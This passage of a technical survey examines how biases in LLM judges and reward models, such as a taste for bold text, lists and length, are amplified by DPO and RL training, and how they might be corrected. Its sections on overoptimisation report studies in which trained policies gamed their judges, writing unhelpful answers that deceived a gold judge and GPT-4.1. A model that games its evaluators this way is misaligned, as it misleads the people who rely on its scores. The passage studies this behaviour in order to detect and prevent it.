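Both judges preferred every kind of decoration. The reward models also preferred bold text, but their other preferences varied and were often for text without the decoration. FsfairX preferred answers without emojis, which matches its training data, where emojis were rarer in preferred answers than in rejected ones. These win rates don't measure how strong the preferences are. A reward model almost never gives two different texts the same score, so even a trivial difference counts as a win, whereas GPT-4 called 19% of the bold pairs ties.

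Zhang and colleagues also tested Zephyr's implicit reward, which scored the bold version higher only 37.5% of the time. Zephyr had learned from GPT-4's labels on UltraFeedback, where only about 3% of answers contained bold text. A judge's strong preference for a feature can have little effect on the trained model if few of the labelled answers contain that feature. The GPT-4 that labelled UltraFeedback was also an earlier version, answering different questions.

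People might like bold text and lists because they make an answer easier to read. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this with pairs that had the same content in markdown (the plain-text code for headings, bold and lists) and in ordinary prose. Two annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time, but 30 pairs are too few to distinguish that from indifference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, so not all judges share the bias.

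Even the human figure would have a large effect after DPO. If a labeller prefers markdown 57% of the time when content is equal, the ideal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ uses it 94% of the time. A labeller at 73% pushes the share to practically 100%. The extra preference matters more when content is not equal. Markdown adds 0.28 to an answer's score for the first labeller and 0.99 for the second. If a plain answer's content is better than a formatted one's by 0.5, the first labeller will usually choose the plain answer and the second the formatted one. Zhang and colleagues found real cases where GPT-4 ranked an answer below its rival, then above it after they added bold text.

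### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested how little biased data is enough to bias a reward model. They built a dataset of 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs with clear score differences, removed the examples containing the feature they were testing, and trained a reward model on the rest. They then repeated the training with a few added pairs in which the chosen answer had the feature and the rejected answer was the same text without it.

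| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold, after adding bold pairs | Prefers lists, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The last row corresponds to about 500 pairs. They have so much influence because the two answers in each pair differ only in the feature, so the model can fit the label only by rewarding that feature. No other pairs in the data offset this effect, whereas an ordinary dataset would also contain bold answers that lost. The experiment is therefore close to a worst case, though the first row shows that the model slightly favoured bold text even with no examples of it in the training data.

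### What DPO does with the bias

The researchers then used these reward models, not a prompted judge, to label answers for policy training. But DPO uses only the labels, so a judge that chose the same winners would have produced the same policy.

The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already used a lot of formatting. It wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a training pair. Offline DPO then increased the model's use of both bold text and lists, whichever reward model had supplied the labels, including the one without any added pairs.

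A second experiment compared offline and online training with a single reward model biased towards both features. The starting model was a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely used bold text. In offline DPO, the reward model labelled the starting model's answers to 60,000 prompts once. Iterative DPO split the same prompts into three rounds of 20,000 and used new answers from the latest policy in each round.

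| | Answers with bold text | Answers with a list | Length-controlled win rate | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6 |

Iterative DPO produced more than six times as many answers with bold text as offline DPO. PPO with the same reward model came close to that, so the DPO loss isn't the cause. In both PPO and iterative DPO, the labeller keeps rating new answers.

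As a rough calculation, if 0.37% of the starting model's answers contain bold text, about 1.8% of prompts will have at least one bold answer among five, or some 370 prompts in a round of 20,000. After the first round, the policy used bold text about as often as the offline policy did at the end of its training, which was 4.2% of the time. At that rate, 19% of prompts would have a bold answer that could be rewarded, or nearly 3,900 in the second round, a batch that offline training never gets. The real numbers are probably lower because bold answers cluster on certain prompts, but they would still grow in the same way.

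Formatting is also easier to learn than better content. Bold text takes a few extra tokens and no knowledge, and it works on almost any prompt. When a response wins because its argument is sounder, the policy learns mostly about similar questions. Thousands of pairs can therefore reinforce the same formatting habit, while what they teach about content varies from question to question.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new answers. Zhang and colleagues reset the reference model in every round, which, as with DICE, has much the same effect as lowering $\beta$. Iterative DPO also gained more on the other two measures, so the model had changed more overall, not just towards using bold text.

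The effect does not depend on deliberately adding biased pairs to the training data. An earlier project added none when it trained the same starting model with iterative DPO and a different reward model, and the resulting policy used bold text in 41.5% of its answers.

Choosing among finished answers has a milder effect. In best-of-$n$ selection with the same biased reward model, drawing 256 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct instead of one raised the share of selected answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Selection can only pick from what the policy already writes, and the 256 candidates also differ in content, which affects their scores along with format.

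### Biases that judges and reward models share

By 2026, researchers were testing judges and reward models for many of the same faults. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) introduces a benchmark of judge biases, and *BiasReducer* (2026) applies seven of its tests to reward models, for length, appeals to authority, attractive presentation, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds the number of paragraphs and the overlap between answer and question to the list.

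*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured such biases in five reward models, including one at the top of a leading benchmark. All five scored a confident wrong answer higher than the same answer preceded by a hedge. When the correct answer carried the hedge, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. On questions they otherwise got right, they favored a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Their scores also correlated with how typical a text was of particular language models, a weak counterpart of self-preference. The correlation was about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 for individual models.

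Length bias no longer has a consistent direction, and correcting for it can introduce the opposite bias. The oldest of the five reward models favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to discourage verbosity, penalised long answers and too often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

The evidence on whether AI judges favour longer answers conflicts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on human-rated comparisons and found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and its chance of winning, with a highest value of 0.010. But Soumik tested five of the same models on pairs where one answer was an expanded version of the other, and three of them clearly favoured the longer version. The share of long wins minus the share of short wins was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5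 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, also found that Llama 3.3 70B favoured long answers 9.9 points more than people did.

The results probably conflict because the methods differ. A correlation across natural answers mixes the effects of length and quality, while comparing an answer with an expanded copy keeps the content nearly fixed. Norman and colleagues used a single set of instructions and warn against concluding that the bias has disappeared. The other tests suggest that it persists in some judges.

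### Biases peculiar to comparing answers

Judges differ most clearly in how much the order of two answers affects their verdicts. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated from this by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Qwen gave almost identical verdicts when asked again, so repeating the question wouldn't have exposed the bias.

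An ordinary reward model can't favour an answer for being shown first or second, because it scores each answer without seeing the other. Neither can a prompted judge that rates answers one at a time. Some reward models read both answers together, though, and these could have this bias. It is therefore possible whenever a labeller reads the answers together, whether or not that labeller is a reward model. Fein and colleagues report a position bias in reward models, but it concerns the order of options inside a single text.

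Judges also read instructions, which can bias them too. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve judge biases, several of which come from text other than the answers. For example, the judge's prompt might include a claim that 90% of people prefer the first answer, or the name of the model that wrote each one. A reward model normally receives only the user's prompt and the answer.

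For DPO, these peculiarities matter less than the shared biases. A policy can't control where its answer appears in the comparison, so if the order is random, position bias makes the labels noisier without favouring any kind of answer. But if the judge favours bold text or confident claims, the policy can learn to write them. A policy could also exploit some of the peculiarities by writing the cues into its own answer, for instance by claiming that most experts agree with it.

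### Length-controlled win rates

Evaluators face the same biases when they measure the result. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which Zhang and colleagues used to follow their training runs, fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts and predicts how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(q + b\,\ell)$$

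where $\ell$ is the difference in length, $b$ is the judge's estimated response to it and $q$ is everything else. The length-controlled win rate is $\sigma(q)$. Suppose a policy wins 60% of comparisons and its extra length contributes 0.6 to the log-odds. Removing that contribution leaves a win rate of 45%.

If the policy had gained the same 0.6 by using bold text, it would keep its 60%, because the regression counts formatting as part of $q$ except where formatted answers also run longer. In the iterative DPO run above, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.2% to 33.1%, while the share of answers with bold text rose from almost zero to over a quarter. The maths score also rose by 3.6 points, so some of the improvement was probably real, but the win rate doesn't measure how much.

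The adjustment can also remove too much. If longer answers win because they cover something the short ones leave out, the regression still attributes the advantage to length. And the adjustment changes only the reported score, so a policy trained on biased labels still writes long answers.

Controlling for format as well can change which model ranks first. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight models with an ordinary reward model and again with one trained to ignore bold text and lists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third place to first, and Llama-3-70B fell from second to fifth.

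## Training against a judge while a stronger judge keeps score

Adjusting for length or formatting removes only the biases that someone has thought to measure. A stronger judge that takes no part in training can provide a more general check by scoring the policy as it changes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran this check at Meta and Yale with training judges of several sizes. The stronger judge's scores revealed overoptimisation in most runs. In the others its scores kept rising, but the policy had learned to deceive it.

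The policies were trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method, rather than DPO. How far the results apply to DPO depends on how similarly the two methods respond to a judge's mistakes.

### A gold judge and its smaller copies

The design follows Gao and colleagues' work on reward models. The gold judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It rated about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce its ratings. These smaller judges then supplied the reward for training three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. During training, the gold judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 separate prompts.

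Some of the smaller judges gave a score straight away, without reasoning. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability $p(k)$ for each:

$$s = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,p(k)$$

A judge like this gives an answer a numerical score in one step, much as an explicit reward model does. Liu and colleagues use the term "LLM-judge" for both.

The reasoning judges wrote an analysis before giving a score. They first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning (distillation), then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1 - (\hat s - s)^2/81$, where $\hat s$ is the predicted score and $s$ is the gold score. The reinforcement learning mostly fixed badly formatted output. Only judges of up to 8 billion parameters were trained to reason, because of the cost.

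All the judges had instructions to look for text written to win a high score, since policies in preliminary runs had produced it.

### What carries over to online DPO

In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to each prompt (eight in these runs), and each answer's reward $r_i$ is compared with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the rest less likely. If there were only two answers per prompt, their values would always be equal and opposite, however close the scores. Apart from an adjustment for answer length, the policy would then move in the direction

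$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

which is also the direction of DPO's first step on that pair. If a judge prefers the wrong answer, both methods push the policy the wrong way.

The methods differ more as training continues. DPO's weighting of pairs limits how far the policy moves as the gap between the two answers widens. GRPO has no such limit unless developers add a KL penalty, and Liu and colleagues left it out of their main runs. Their policies could therefore drift further than a DPO policy in the same number of steps.

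The length of training matters too. The policies that deceived the gold judge needed 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores rose sharply. Guo and colleagues ran online DPO for thousands of steps, which might be long enough for a policy to learn similar tricks, although their batches were smaller. Three rounds of iterative DPO might be too few.

Offline DPO doesn't let the policy search for the judge's errors. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that PPO overoptimised severely against a reward model, while offline DPO, which didn't use the reward model during training, did better. But the paper also describes DPO's overfitting to its dataset as "a different manner of over-optimization".

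### Judges that score without reasoning

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge overoptimised. Most eventually got the top score of 9 from the training judge, while the gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, so they would help a developer who knew when to stop training. The training judge's score can't be used to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising after the gold judge's score peaks.

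One of the two remedies Liu and colleagues tried with the largest judge was a KL penalty. They trained the Llama policy with the penalty at four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, and the policy overoptimised at every strength. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding for reward models. It also suggests that DPO's pull towards the reference model wouldn't be enough to prevent overoptimisation, although the test covered only one judge and one policy.

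For the other remedy, the gold judge wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each prompt. The 14B judge used these rubrics both in training and when scoring the policy's answers. The rubrics brought its ratings closer to the gold judge's, but the policies still overoptimised.

### Similar agreement, opposite outcomes

Before training any policies, the researchers measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 answers from existing models. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

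| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.34 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning learned without distillation | 85.10 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without distillation | 85.99 | Rose, then fell |

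The 4B judge with distilled reasoning and the 8B judge without distillation had nearly the same agreement, but training against them led to opposite results. Training against the judge with the highest agreement produced policies that the gold judge ended up rating poorly.

Reasoning alone didn't determine the outcome either. Policies trained against an ordinary Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge with no extra training, improved only slightly in gold score. A distilled 1.7B judge delayed the decline and made it milder but didn't prevent it. Overoptimisation was more severe when the 8B judge learned from analyses averaging 43 tokens than when it learned from analyses of about 200 tokens. The full analyses, averaging 982 tokens, gave the best results on average.

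A test on existing answers can measure a judge's everyday errors accurately and still miss the ones that training will exploit. Suppose a judge greatly overrates a kind of answer that models normally write once in 10,000 times. A sample of 738 answers has a 7% chance of including at least one. If a policy starts producing that kind of answer during training, it may end up writing little else.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's errors a policy would find. They used GRPO on maths problems, with a judge that compared each answer with the correct solution, and examined 14 kinds of worthless answer that were known to fool some judges. For each kind they calculated its "exposure", the number of times per training step that the policy could expect to be rewarded for it:

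$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

$N$ is the number of answers per step (256 here), $p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that are of this kind, and $a$ is how often the judge accepts them. A trick that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. One that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so the policy should learn the first trick sooner even though the judge is better at catching it.

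In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, the first kind of answer to take over had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict exploitation. In one comparison, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

These runs don't show how common such failures are in practice. The starting model gave answers of the 14 kinds only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, so Lyu and colleagues planted examples in its fine-tuning data to make exploitation possible.

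They also found exploitation only on hard problems, where a worthless answer that the judge wrongly accepts may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. DPO should have a similar weakness when it trains on the best and worst of several answers. The worthless answer is always chosen as the best if the judge accepts no other, but only one time in six if it is among six of eight answers the judge accepts and ties are broken at random.

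### Policies that deceived the gold judge

With the 4B and 8B distilled judges, the gold judge's scores rose slowly at first and then much faster. Since the experiment treats those scores as ground truth, overoptimisation seemed to have been solved.

Liu and colleagues then read 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge. The policy consistently gave unhelpful answers presented in a way that made a judge accept them as correct. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against this specific behaviour, but the gold judge still gave high scores.

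Distillation may explain why a policy trained against a small judge could get undeserved high scores from a much larger one. The small judge learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, so it probably picked up some of the gold judge's blind spots as well as its skill. A policy that exploits a shared blind spot scores well with both. Judges trained without the gold judge's reasoning would have more errors of their own, which the gold judge could detect. Liu and colleagues emphasize the benefits of detailed supervision more, but the two explanations are compatible.

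The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no role in the experiment. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The benchmark uses different prompts from the training setup, and comparisons instead of scores. The table gives win rates after the benchmark's adjustment for style. One Llama policy learned from the 4B judge that scores single answers, and the other from an 8B reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers.

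| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

An 8-billion-parameter policy misled the judge and so appeared to write better than Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1. The pairwise version also misled the judge and came close to o3 on both sets of prompts. Without the style adjustment, it won 99.2% of the creative-writing comparisons and 97.2% of the others. The adjustment removed only part of the false advantage, which came more from what the text led the judge to believe about the task than from its length or layout.

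The pairwise result is the closer parallel to online DPO. Each answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers that it beat. This estimates the judge's win rate, which also drives the first step of online DPO. Training took about six times as long as with a scoring judge, so Liu and colleagues ran this experiment on a smaller scale.

The two Qwen policies trained with scoring judges didn't become as persuasive as the Llama policy and scored lower on Arena-Hard. The researchers attribute this to differences between the starting models.

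### Why a second judge's approval is weak evidence

A second judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can still be a poor measure of a policy trained to persuade judges. Suppose it approves 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. If half of all answers are good, an approved answer is good about 90% of the time. Now suppose training leads the policy to write bad answers that the second judge approves 90% of the time. If half of the policy's answers are still good, an approved answer is good only about 51% of the time.

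In this example, the second judge's accuracy hasn't changed on good answers or on other models' bad answers, so a standard benchmark would reveal no problem. The errors that matter are the ones it makes on this policy's answers, and measuring them requires a source of truth other than the judge.

GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the Arena-Hard result could partly reflect weaknesses the two models share. Arena-Hard also supports Gemini 2.5 as a judge, which would have been a more independent test. But even a judge from another company might not have ruled out shared weaknesses, because judges from three model families unanimously accepted many of the wrong maths answers in Zhou's experiments.

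Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, warns against treating an independent evaluation as an oracle. With the 4B and 8B judges trained on the gold judge's full reasoning, the training score and the gold score rose together, so the usual sign of overoptimisation never appeared.

A measure of task success can reveal what another judge would miss. In a deployed system that Wahi describes, developers automatically revised a model's prompt to satisfy a judge. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly because the model had adopted vocabulary that the judge rewarded. The model's precision in identifying defects didn't change. For the Llama policy, reading 100 answers served the same purpose as a measure of task success.

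### Can a better judge improve DPO?

A judge's benchmark accuracy may be more useful in offline DPO, where the policy can't adapt to the judge. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained RISE, a 32-billion-parameter judge, and compared it with GPT-4o as a source of DPO labels.

RISE first learned from GPT-4o's written judgments on pairs with known correct labels. The researchers kept only judgments that were right in both answer orders, and balanced the data so that the better answer was equally likely to be the longer or shorter one. They then had RISE write several judgments on each pair that GPT-4o had failed to label correctly and consistently. Using DPO, they trained RISE to prefer the correct judgments. RISE scored 92.7 on RewardBench, compared with 86.7 for GPT-4o.

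To build training pairs for a policy, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and had the judge compare them in a knockout tournament. The two best and two worst answers formed the pairs. GPT-4o then graded the trained policies on AlignBench, a benchmark of Chinese prompts.

| Labels used for DPO | Average | Language | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 7.20 | 7.61 | 7.41 |
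| GPT-4o | 7.40 | 7.95 | 7.68 |
| RISE | 7.60 | 7.97 | 7.79 |

Training on RISE's labels gave twice the average improvement of training on GPT-4o's. The result is more convincing because GPT-4o was also the grader, which should, if anything, have favoured the policy trained on its own labels.

The size of the advantage is less certain. RISE leads by 0.02 in language and 0.11 in reasoning but by 0.20 on average, and every average in the table is lower than both of the scores beside it. Neither is possible if the averages are based on those two scores alone, so they must include something else or contain an error. The experiment also used a single internal model and had no human evaluation. It supports the idea that a specially trained judge can outdo a larger general one, but it doesn't show precisely by how much.

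Better labels don't always lead to a better policy, even offline. When Geng and colleagues replaced their model-size rule with GPT-4o's judgments, average performance didn't improve. The larger model's answer was usually the better one in their pairs, so the judge could add little. The task was harder in RISE, where one policy wrote all 16 answers and model size couldn't separate them.

### Overoptimisation under DPO itself

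The clearest demonstration of judge overoptimisation with DPO is still Zhou's maths experiment, in which a model's approval of its own answers rose while its accuracy stayed flat. Few studies have repeated it with a separate judge.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that rewards rose in each of two rounds of DPO, with no sign of reward hacking in the outputs. The experiment started from UltraFeedback and used the Skywork reward model to pick improved answers for each round. Two rounds may be too few for the policy to learn to exploit the labeller's weaknesses, and Skywork is a trained reward model, not a prompted judge.

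In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) used a prompted judge and ran into problems. Qian wanted to make a 0.6-billion-parameter model's short Chinese essays sound less like AI writing. The judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, first had to pass a test of 16 pairs with known answers, and it got all of them right. It then compared each pair of essays in both orders, and DPO used only the pairs on which the two verdicts agreed.

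The judge chose the shorter essay in 68% of those pairs. If two essays were otherwise equal, a 68% preference would give the shorter one odds of about 1,900 to 1 in the ideal DPO solution at $\beta = 0.1$, the value used here. The prompts asked for about 300 characters:

| Training data | Median length in characters |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 237 |
| 89 pairs | 151 |
| 240 pairs | 75 |
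| 90 pairs with nearly equal lengths | 121 |

No training pair differed by more than 100 characters, yet the median essay became 162 characters shorter. DPO amplified a small difference in the data well beyond what any example showed, as it did with the policy that learned to write 81 headings.

Matching lengths within each pair didn't solve the problem. Qian suggests that the conversational style favoured by the judge tends to be brief. If so, the policy can learn brevity from the style even when length doesn't predict the label.

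The same judge preferred the model trained on 89 pairs to the starting model in 18 of 24 comparisons and scored four as ties. Qian rejected the model that wrote 75-character essays because it failed a length requirement set before training, so the judge never evaluated it. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn an exaggerated form of a judge's preference, but not that the judge's approval can rise while quality falls. The small model and the lack of a comparison with human labels also limit what the experiment can show about judges in general.

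The length requirement was useful because DPO's loss doesn't reliably reveal this kind of failure. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that even the loss on held-out pairs is a poor guide to when to stop training, because it doesn't measure the answers the policy writes. In Qian's experiment, the essays could keep getting shorter while the model got better at predicting the judge's choices.

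## Correcting a biased judge with human labels or a changed loss

Developers can have people label a few of the pairs that a judge has already labelled, use the disagreements to see how the judge errs, and adjust all of its other labels accordingly. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) builds this correction into the DPO loss. Other researchers choose the judge's pairs more carefully, make the loss more conservative or retrain the judge. Most of these remedies rely on answers collected in advance, so they may fail once the policy starts producing different answers.

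### Subtracting the judge's error

Let $g$ be the probability that a person prefers the first of two answers, and $\tilde g$ the probability that the judge does. Xia and colleagues call the judge biased wherever these probabilities differ. Their data consist of $N$ pairs labelled only by the judge and a smaller set of $n$ pairs labelled by both the judge and people.

Write $\hat z$ for the judge's label and $z$ for the human one, with 1 meaning that the first answer wins and 0 that the second does. If $\ell(z)$ is the ordinary DPO loss on a pair given a label, the corrected loss, called debiased DPO or DDPO, is

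$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DDPO}} = \frac1N\sum_{j}\ell_j(\hat z_j) \;-\; \frac1n\sum_{i} w_i\big[\ell_i(\hat z_i)-\ell_i(z_i)\big]$$

The first sum is the DPO loss on the judge's labels. The second uses the human-labelled pairs to estimate how much the judge's labels distort that loss. When different models wrote the two sets of answers, the weight $w_i$ makes a human-labelled pair count for more if its answers are typical of the AI-labelled set. If the same model wrote both sets, $w_i = 1$.

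The correction is simpler than it looks. Because $-\log\sigma(h) + \log\sigma(-h) = -h$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DDPO}} = \frac1N\sum_{j}\ell_j(\hat z_j) \;+\; \frac1n\sum_{i} w_i\,(\hat z_i - z_i)\,h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the implicit reward of the first answer minus that of the second. Pairs on which the judge and the person agree drop out. Each disagreement pushes the policy towards the person's choice with constant force, whereas DPO's usual push fades once the policy ranks a pair correctly. A network flexible enough to fit these few pairs separately could therefore lower the loss forever by widening their gaps. The theory rules this out by assuming that rewards are bounded, but in practice developers may need to stop training early.

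### A worked example with 200 human labels

Take the judge from the start, which picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time. It labels 10,000 pairs. People label another 200 from the same source, which the judge also labels:

| | People pick the long answer | People pick the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks the long answer | 80 | 60 |
| Judge picks the short answer | 20 | 40 |

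The judge chose the long answer 140 times and people chose it 100 times, so the average of $\hat z - z$ is $(60-20)/200 = 0.2$. The corrected loss is lowest where $\sigma(h) = 0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$, so length adds no reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy writes long answers half the time instead of 99.98% of the time.

A different 200 pairs would have given a slightly different correction. The corrected preference of 50% has a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points. If it had been 54.3%, the ideal policy would write the long answer 85% of the time. A low $\beta$ amplifies errors in the correction just as it amplifies the original bias. Reducing the correction's standard error to 1 point would take about 3,600 human labels.

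The 200 human labels alone would have given a standard error of only 3.5 points. Adding the 10,000 AI labels made the estimate less precise, because the judge disagreed with people on 80 of the 200 pairs and each disagreement adds noise. A judge with the same 20-point bias that disagreed on only 44 pairs, 42 in one direction and 2 in the other, would have given a standard error of 3.0 points. The correction is worthwhile when the judge is usually right and its errors are mostly in one direction.

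### The guarantee and the experiments

Xia and colleagues bound how much average reward the trained policy loses compared with the best one:

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert\hat w - w\rVert\right]\right)$$

Here $v$ measures how flexible the class of policies is, $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and the last term is the error from estimating the weights. A more accurate judge reduces the number of human labels needed. The proof assumes that human preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, that some policy in the class represents them exactly, and that the class isn't too complex.

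It also assumes that the reference model gives every answer a probability of at least $\epsilon$. Those probabilities add up to one, so $\epsilon$ can't exceed one divided by the number of possible answers. Free text has so many possible answers that $\epsilon$ must be tiny, which makes the bound extremely large. The bound describes how the error should shrink with more data, but a developer can't use it to work out how many labels to buy.

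In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues made the "AI" labels by flipping 40% of the true labels at random, then restored the true label for 20% of the pairs. Another experiment used a real AI judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and the larger Qwen3-30B in place of human labelers. The table gives win rates against the starting model for film reviews and against the datasets' reference answers for the other tasks.

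| Task and source of errors | DPO on the mixed labels | DDPO | DPO on all the true labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, weak judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

Random flips are a mild kind of bias. They turn a true preference of 90% into one of 58%, which still favours the same answer, and they don't favour any style. A length bias can reverse the preference. DDPO closed less of the gap with the weak judge, which made errors of its own. Qwen3-30B also did the final grading in that experiment, so "true" means agreement with another judge.

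The comparison also lacks a policy trained on the human labels alone. The worked example suggests that such a policy might have done as well when disagreement is near 40%, as it is in all four rows.

For online training, Xia and colleagues propose DIPO, a version based on IPO. The judge estimates how often the policy's new answers beat the reference model's. Human-labelled pairs, reweighted towards the policy's current answers, are used to estimate how much the judge overestimates this rate. Xia and colleagues prove that this method beats using human labels alone, but only if the judge's error shrinks towards zero as the data grow. They tested the correction in a summarization experiment with Qwen3-30B as the judge and gpt-oss-20b in place of human labellers. It raised the win rate from 77.6% to 79.0%, about a fifth of the way to the 84.3% reached when gpt-oss-20b supplied every label, although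 the two models agreed on 78% of pairs.

### Choosing which pairs to label

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing which pairs the judge should label, allowing for the judge's bias. People label a separate, trusted sample. Since human labels are scarce, developers might instead want to use them on the most informative pairs.

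A judge that seems well calibrated across all pairs can be biased on a selected subset. Suppose it overrates the first answer by 10 points on half of all pairs and underrates it by 10 on the other half, so its errors average to zero. If a selection rule takes 80% of its pairs from the first half, the judge overrates the first answer by an average of 6 points on the selected pairs.

Du and colleagues therefore model people and judge together:

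$$P(\text{person picks } y_1) = \sigma(X^\top\theta), \qquad P(\text{judge picks } y_1) = \sigma(X^\top\theta + W^\top a)$$

$X$ contains the differences people care about between the two answers, and $W$ contains the other differences that sway the judge. The aim is to learn the human preference $\theta$ without mistaking $a$ for part of it.

Imagine that $X$ is a difference in quality and $W$ a difference in length. If the better answer is always longer by a matching amount, the judge's labels reveal only the sum $\theta + a$, however many there are. Pairs in which the better answer is shorter reveal $\theta - a$, and with both kinds the two can be separated. The method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), looks for such a mixture. It measures the information left about $\theta$ as

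$$I_{\mathrm{eff}} = A - C D^{-1} C^\top$$

where $A$ is the apparent information about human preferences, $D$ is the information about the judge's bias and $C$ is the overlap between them. NAOD also gives more weight to errors in $\theta$ that would change the policy's answers.

If the judge's bias could take any form that human preferences can, the judge's labels would add nothing to the human ones. So this kind of correction always depends on an assumption about the form of the bias.

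The guarantee concerns large samples. With $n$ judge labels, no estimator can have a worst-case expected loss much below $\Phi/n$ for parameters close to the true ones. $\Phi$ depends on the chosen pairs, and NAOD minimises it. Du and colleagues also construct an estimator that reaches this limit. But $W$ must be correct. If developers have to learn it from $m$ earlier comparisons, the expected loss is about

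$$\frac{\Phi}{n} + \frac{C_P}{m}$$

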